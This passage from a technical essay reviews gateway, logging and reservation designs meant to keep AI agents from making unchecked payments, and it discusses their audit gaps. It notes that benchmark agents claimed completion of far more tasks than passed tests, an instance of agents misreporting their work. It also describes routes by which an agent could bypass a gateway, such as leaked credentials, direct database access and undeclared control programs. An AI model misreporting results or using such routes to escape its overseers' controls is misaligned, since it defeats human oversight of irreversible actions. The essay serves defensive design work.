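An agent might be able to mark invoice 4711 as paid through the tool server, a database password, a script or a spreadsheet import. If any one of these paths is unchecked, the action is open to bypass. SpecHarness claims to prevent bypasses only for actions whose paths pass an audit. For other actions on isolated channels, it checks the result afterwards.

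Such audits are easy to get wrong. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes an operating system that puts the gateway in the kernel, the core program that controls the rest of the system. The first version of the preprint claimed that all 123 paths went through the gateway. The revised version lists 59 paths and reports that six of them reach protected resources without going through it. Son, an independent researcher, built the system and could inspect and change all of it, whereas an accounts department depends on software from many suppliers.

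*ZeroGate* recommends a test in which the operator calls the destination directly with the agent's own credentials, then stops the gateway and checks that no other program can send the protected request. For the accounts agent, both attempts to pay Hartmann should fail. The test has to cover retries, background programs and any other credentials the agent can reach. Even then, it doesn't show that untested routes are blocked.

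Kodathala describes three ways to close the gaps, from weakest to strongest. A program can scan the agent's configuration for tools that duplicate the gateway's. The company can put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. Or it can keep all secrets on the gateway, so the agent uses a placeholder for a password and the gateway fills in the real one after authorizing the call.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) applies the third idea to cloud services, where every route that can make changes accepts only the broker's credentials. This makes the audit easier, because the company can list the credentials that the payment service accepts instead of everything the agent's computer might do. But exclusive credentials control only who can send a command. They would not stop the database trigger from writing its notification, because the trigger runs inside the backend after the gateway's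 command arrives.

### Proof of Execution

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) builds several of these conditions into one design, developed by AlphaBitCore, where Rhodes and Kang work. The design gives planning, enforcement, effects and record-keeping to separate components, so the component that proposes an action cannot also carry it out and certify it. The Hartmann payment would go as follows.

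1. The planner, here the agent, proposes the payment under a *contract*. This states whom the agent acts for, what it may do, which policy applies and for how long.
2. The gateway allows or denies the proposal and signs its decision.
3. The effector, the only component with credentials to make lasting changes, sends a description of the payment to the recorder and waits.
4. The recorder signs this entry, links it by hash to the previous one and sends an acknowledgement.
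5. The effector makes the payment.
6. A validator checks the log, and the gateway's key signs a certificate only if every check passes.

After confirming that the log is well formed, the validator makes five checks:

- The execution began with a valid approval under a contract that was in force.
- Every entry with an effect refers to a gateway decision that allowed that kind of action.
- Nothing that followed from a denial had an effect.
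- The log's signatures, hashes and order are intact.
- The recorded inputs, such as the policy and the tools' replies, match their hashes, so that someone can replay the execution.

All five checks examine the log, so they cannot detect a payment that never entered it. Rhodes and Kang therefore need an assumption called *trace completeness*. For every lasting change *m* within a declared boundary, there must be an entry *e* that describes *m*, with

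Seal(*e*) < Commit(*m*),

which means that the recorder signed the entry before the change took effect. They show that this follows if only the effector's credentials can make changes, the effector always waits for the recorder's acknowledgement, and nobody has stolen the recorder's key. If the effector's credentials leak, the proof no longer applies, because a thief could pay without telling the recorder.

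Their main theorem bounds the chance that an attacker gets an execution past the validator even though it breaks one of the design's guarantees:

chance ≤ δ + ε<sub>tc</sub> + ε<sub>dep</sub> + ε<sub>clock</sub>.

Here δ is the negligible chance of breaking the signatures or hashes. The other terms are the chances of an unrecorded effect, an undeclared input and a clock fault. Rhodes and Kang do not estimate these three, which depend on how well a company runs the system, so the theorem is more useful as a list of what to protect than as a measure of safety.

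Trace completeness guarantees that every payment has a log entry, but an entry may have no payment. If the effector crashed between steps 4 and 5, the log would describe a payment that Hartmann never received. To vouch for the payment, the effector would have to check the result and then add a second entry.

In the prototype, the checks and records added about 2.7 milliseconds to an execution. This raised the time for a single action by 65.9%, from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds, and the time for a batch of 50 parallel actions by 4.4%, from 61.2 to 63.9 milliseconds. The delay would hardly matter compared with the time a bank transfer takes.

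The validator also rejected every attack in 10,000 trials with altered logs and 10,000 with actions that had skipped the gateway. But those bypasses left entries for the validator to find. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that the results confirm the mechanism but don't establish security. The prototype ran on one computer, and they describe the measurements as preliminary.

### Limiting an approval to one effect

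A design from Information Engineering University deals more directly with lost replies. Tong, Dai and Guo (2026), in *AID-Guard*, give each approved use a *reservation* and guarantee that it leads to at most one effect. If *E*(*r*) is the set of effects charged to reservation *r*, then

|*E*(*r*)| ≤ 1.

AID-Guard rechecks the exact request and the payment service's current data just before it sends the payment. If the reply goes missing, the reservation stays in use, so nobody can obtain a replacement approval and pay again. AID-Guard then queries the service. Even if the query finds no payment, the service must permanently cancel the original request, so that it fails if it arrives late, before AID-Guard can release the reservation or allow one replacement.

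The service must therefore be able to identify the original request reliably, cancel it permanently, distinguish a completed payment from a cancelled one, and keep that answer for long enough. If the service can't do this, AID-Guard leaves an ambiguous payment "uncertain and charged", and someone has to establish the outcome another way.

Tong and colleagues tested the cancellation method on Stripe's test system. In each of 30 trials, Stripe cancelled the original payment, rejected a later attempt to confirm it and completed exactly one replacement. In 30 more trials, the researchers sent the confirmation and the cancellation at the same time, and the cancellation took effect first every time. These tests therefore include no case in which a payment went through before it could be cancelled, although other trials covered successful payments.

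The guarantee also holds only if the company has declared every route to an effect. AID-Guard checks the declared routes but doesn't search for missing ones. In the main experiment, it accounted for all 39 items on its list, but a control program with separate credentials made the same change without going through AID-Guard. The researchers kept those credentials from the agent because access to them would have invalidated the guarantee.

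AID-Guard is much slower than Proof of Execution's prototype. It raised the median time for a successful action from 2.9 to 6.8 seconds. Recovery took 10.0 seconds on average after a lost reply and 14.5 seconds when it involved cancelling the original request. AID-Guard's strictest approvals also stopped legitimate work. One model completed 41 of 48 ordinary tasks without protection and 20 with it, and another fell from 42 to 25. Most of the additional failures came from calls whose arguments didn't match the approved ones.

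The guarantee rules out a second payment, but AID-Guard still needs a result from the payment service to confirm that the service made the first one.

### Refusing actions that leave no record

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) addresses a different failure, in which an action succeeds but leaves no evidence. In its design, a gateway refuses any action unless six conditions hold. The fifth is that the gateway can reach its evidence store, where it writes a record before the action runs.

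If payments have to pass through the gateway, this prevents unrecorded ones, but a fault in the evidence store would stop the company from paying anyone. Blocking actions that can't be recorded seems sensible for large transfers but excessive for something like reading a supplier's address. As in Proof of Execution, a record made before the payment can't show that it succeeded.

It also does not show that the payment was right. Muruaga's design restricts types of action and combinations of them, and leaves other software to check individual arguments. In a benchmark of attacks, it blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, which required a forbidden combination. Of 510 attacks aimed at direct harm, 60.4% succeeded, because they needed only one action of a permitted type. A payment to the wrong supplier could get through in the same way, unless its size or risk triggered a separate approval.

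Muruaga, an independent researcher, reports that 99% of authorization decisions took no more than 0.24 milliseconds. That figure excludes the time needed to write to the evidence store, so it doesn't measure how much time the recording rule adds. All the benchmarks were synthetic.

### An illustration with five links

The following numbers are invented, because nobody has measured these probabilities for real agents. Suppose the Hartmann payment turns out well only if five links hold:

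1. The approver accepted the payment that the sender meant.
2. The gateway sent the request that the approver accepted.
3. The facts behind the approval still held.
4. The backend carried out the request exactly once.
5. The payment left no unwanted effect.

If each link holds with probability 0.99, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of a good outcome is

0.99<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.951.

Now add a final check that catches 90% of the failures and never rejects a good outcome. Of 1,000 payments, about 951 are good and 49 are bad. The check catches 44 of the bad ones and misses five, so it accepts 956 payments. The share of accepted payments that are good is

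0.951 / (0.951 + 0.1 × 0.049) ≈ 0.995.

Complete mediation with binding mainly improves links 2 and 3, because the gateway can confirm the request and the facts just before it acts. It can help with link 4 by preventing duplicates, but it can't make the backend succeed. It does little for the sender's mistakes in link 1 or for hidden triggers in link 5. The table shows the result if mediation makes links 2 and 3 perfect and leaves the other three at 0.99.

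| Arrangement | Good payments per 1,000 | Payments accepted | Good share of accepted payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither improvement | 951 | 1,000 | 95.1% |
| Final check only | 951 | 956 | 99.5% |
| Perfect mediation of links 2 and 3 only | 970 | 1,000 | 97.0% |
| Both | 970 | 973 | 99.7% |

The final check gives the sender more confidence in the payments it accepts, but it does not correct bad ones. Mediation prevents about 19 bad payments but leaves the sender less certain about the rest.

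A 90% detection rate may also be optimistic. About ten of the 49 bad payments fail at link 1, and a program that compares results with the approval can't detect them. Even if it caught all the others, it would catch only about 80% of the bad payments. The detection rate would reach 90% only if the person who wanted the payments spotted about half of the remaining ten.

### When a final check is too late or impossible

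For an irreversible action, preventing a mistake may matter more than detecting it. If the payments in the illustration went to fraudsters, the final check would accurately record the 44 losses but not prevent them. *AgentBouncer* (2026) checks earlier. It intercepts system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system, before the operating system carries them out. If an apparently harmless tool tries to delete a file, AgentBouncer can block the deletion and let the rest of the tool's work continue. However, it uses a language model to decide what to deny, so it can still allow harmful operations or block useful ones.

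A final check also takes time. Waiting for a bank to settle a payment, for example, may delay the next task for days. Some services offer no way to look up what they did, so the sender can't get end-to-end confirmation.

These are good reasons to put more effort into the gateway. If a company can't see inside a service, a complete record of what the gateway sent may be the best evidence available, even though it can't show whether the action was carried out as intended. For small payments to a service that rarely fails, a company might reasonably accept that risk.

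### Responsibility and trust

In *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, Moors observes that most applications rely on TCP to check file transfers for errors, even though TCP can't detect damage that occurs while the computer writes the file to disk. A full check would require reading the file back, which doubles the work for the receiving disk, and the checking program could itself contain a mistake. Since errors inside a computer are rare, most programmers trust the computer and skip the check.

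Moors concludes that the right place for a function depends on who is responsible for it and how far they can trust the other components. For example, he argues that the network should control congestion on the internet, because it is responsible for preventing congestion and can't rely on every computer to slow down voluntarily.

The same reasoning supports using a gateway to enforce the supplier blocklist. The company is responsible for keeping its agents from paying blocked suppliers, and it can't rely on every agent to comply. Being at the end of the path doesn't justify leaving the decision to the agent.

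The accounts department is responsible for getting Hartmann paid. If it runs the gateway, has tested for other routes and knows that the payment service rarely fails, it may reasonably accept the gateway's report for routine payments. It should be less willing to if an outside company runs the gateway, or if a mistake would be expensive. The department can still use Saltzer and colleagues' argument to identify what evidence it would be missing, and Moors's to help judge whether that evidence is worth getting.

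Moors also points out that a check at the far end may reveal a fault without showing which component caused it. If the bank statement shows €12,000 instead of €1,200, the department knows something went wrong, but the agent, the gateway or the tool server could have changed the amount. Records from each component would help the department find the fault and stop it from happening again.

### Prevention and confirmation

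Controlling which payments can happen is different from having evidence of which ones did. A gateway that refused every request would prevent every wrong payment that had to pass through it, but Hartmann would never be paid. A bank statement could confirm that Hartmann received €1,200, but it would not have prevented a payment of €12,000.

SpecHarness separates permission for an action from confirmation of its result. When an agent asks to process some data, permission establishes only that the action's arguments, order and preconditions are acceptable. SpecHarness records the requirement as satisfied after a separate program confirms, for example, that the output file has the right shape and contains no infinite values. Li and colleagues' results on a benchmark of 87 tasks support this separate check. Across seven models, the share of tasks that agents claimed to have completed was 28.7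 to 37.9 percentage points higher than the share that passed the official tests.

A single gateway can refuse a payment that breaks a rule, send an approved one, and then look up the amount and payee at the bank. This lookup is the far-end check, done on the sender's behalf. The gateway can then vouch for the payment to the extent that the bank's records are accurate and the sender trusts whoever runs the gateway. Without the lookup, exclusive credentials and a perfect log can show what the gateway sent and that no other payment went out through a route the company had closed, but not that Hartmann received the money.
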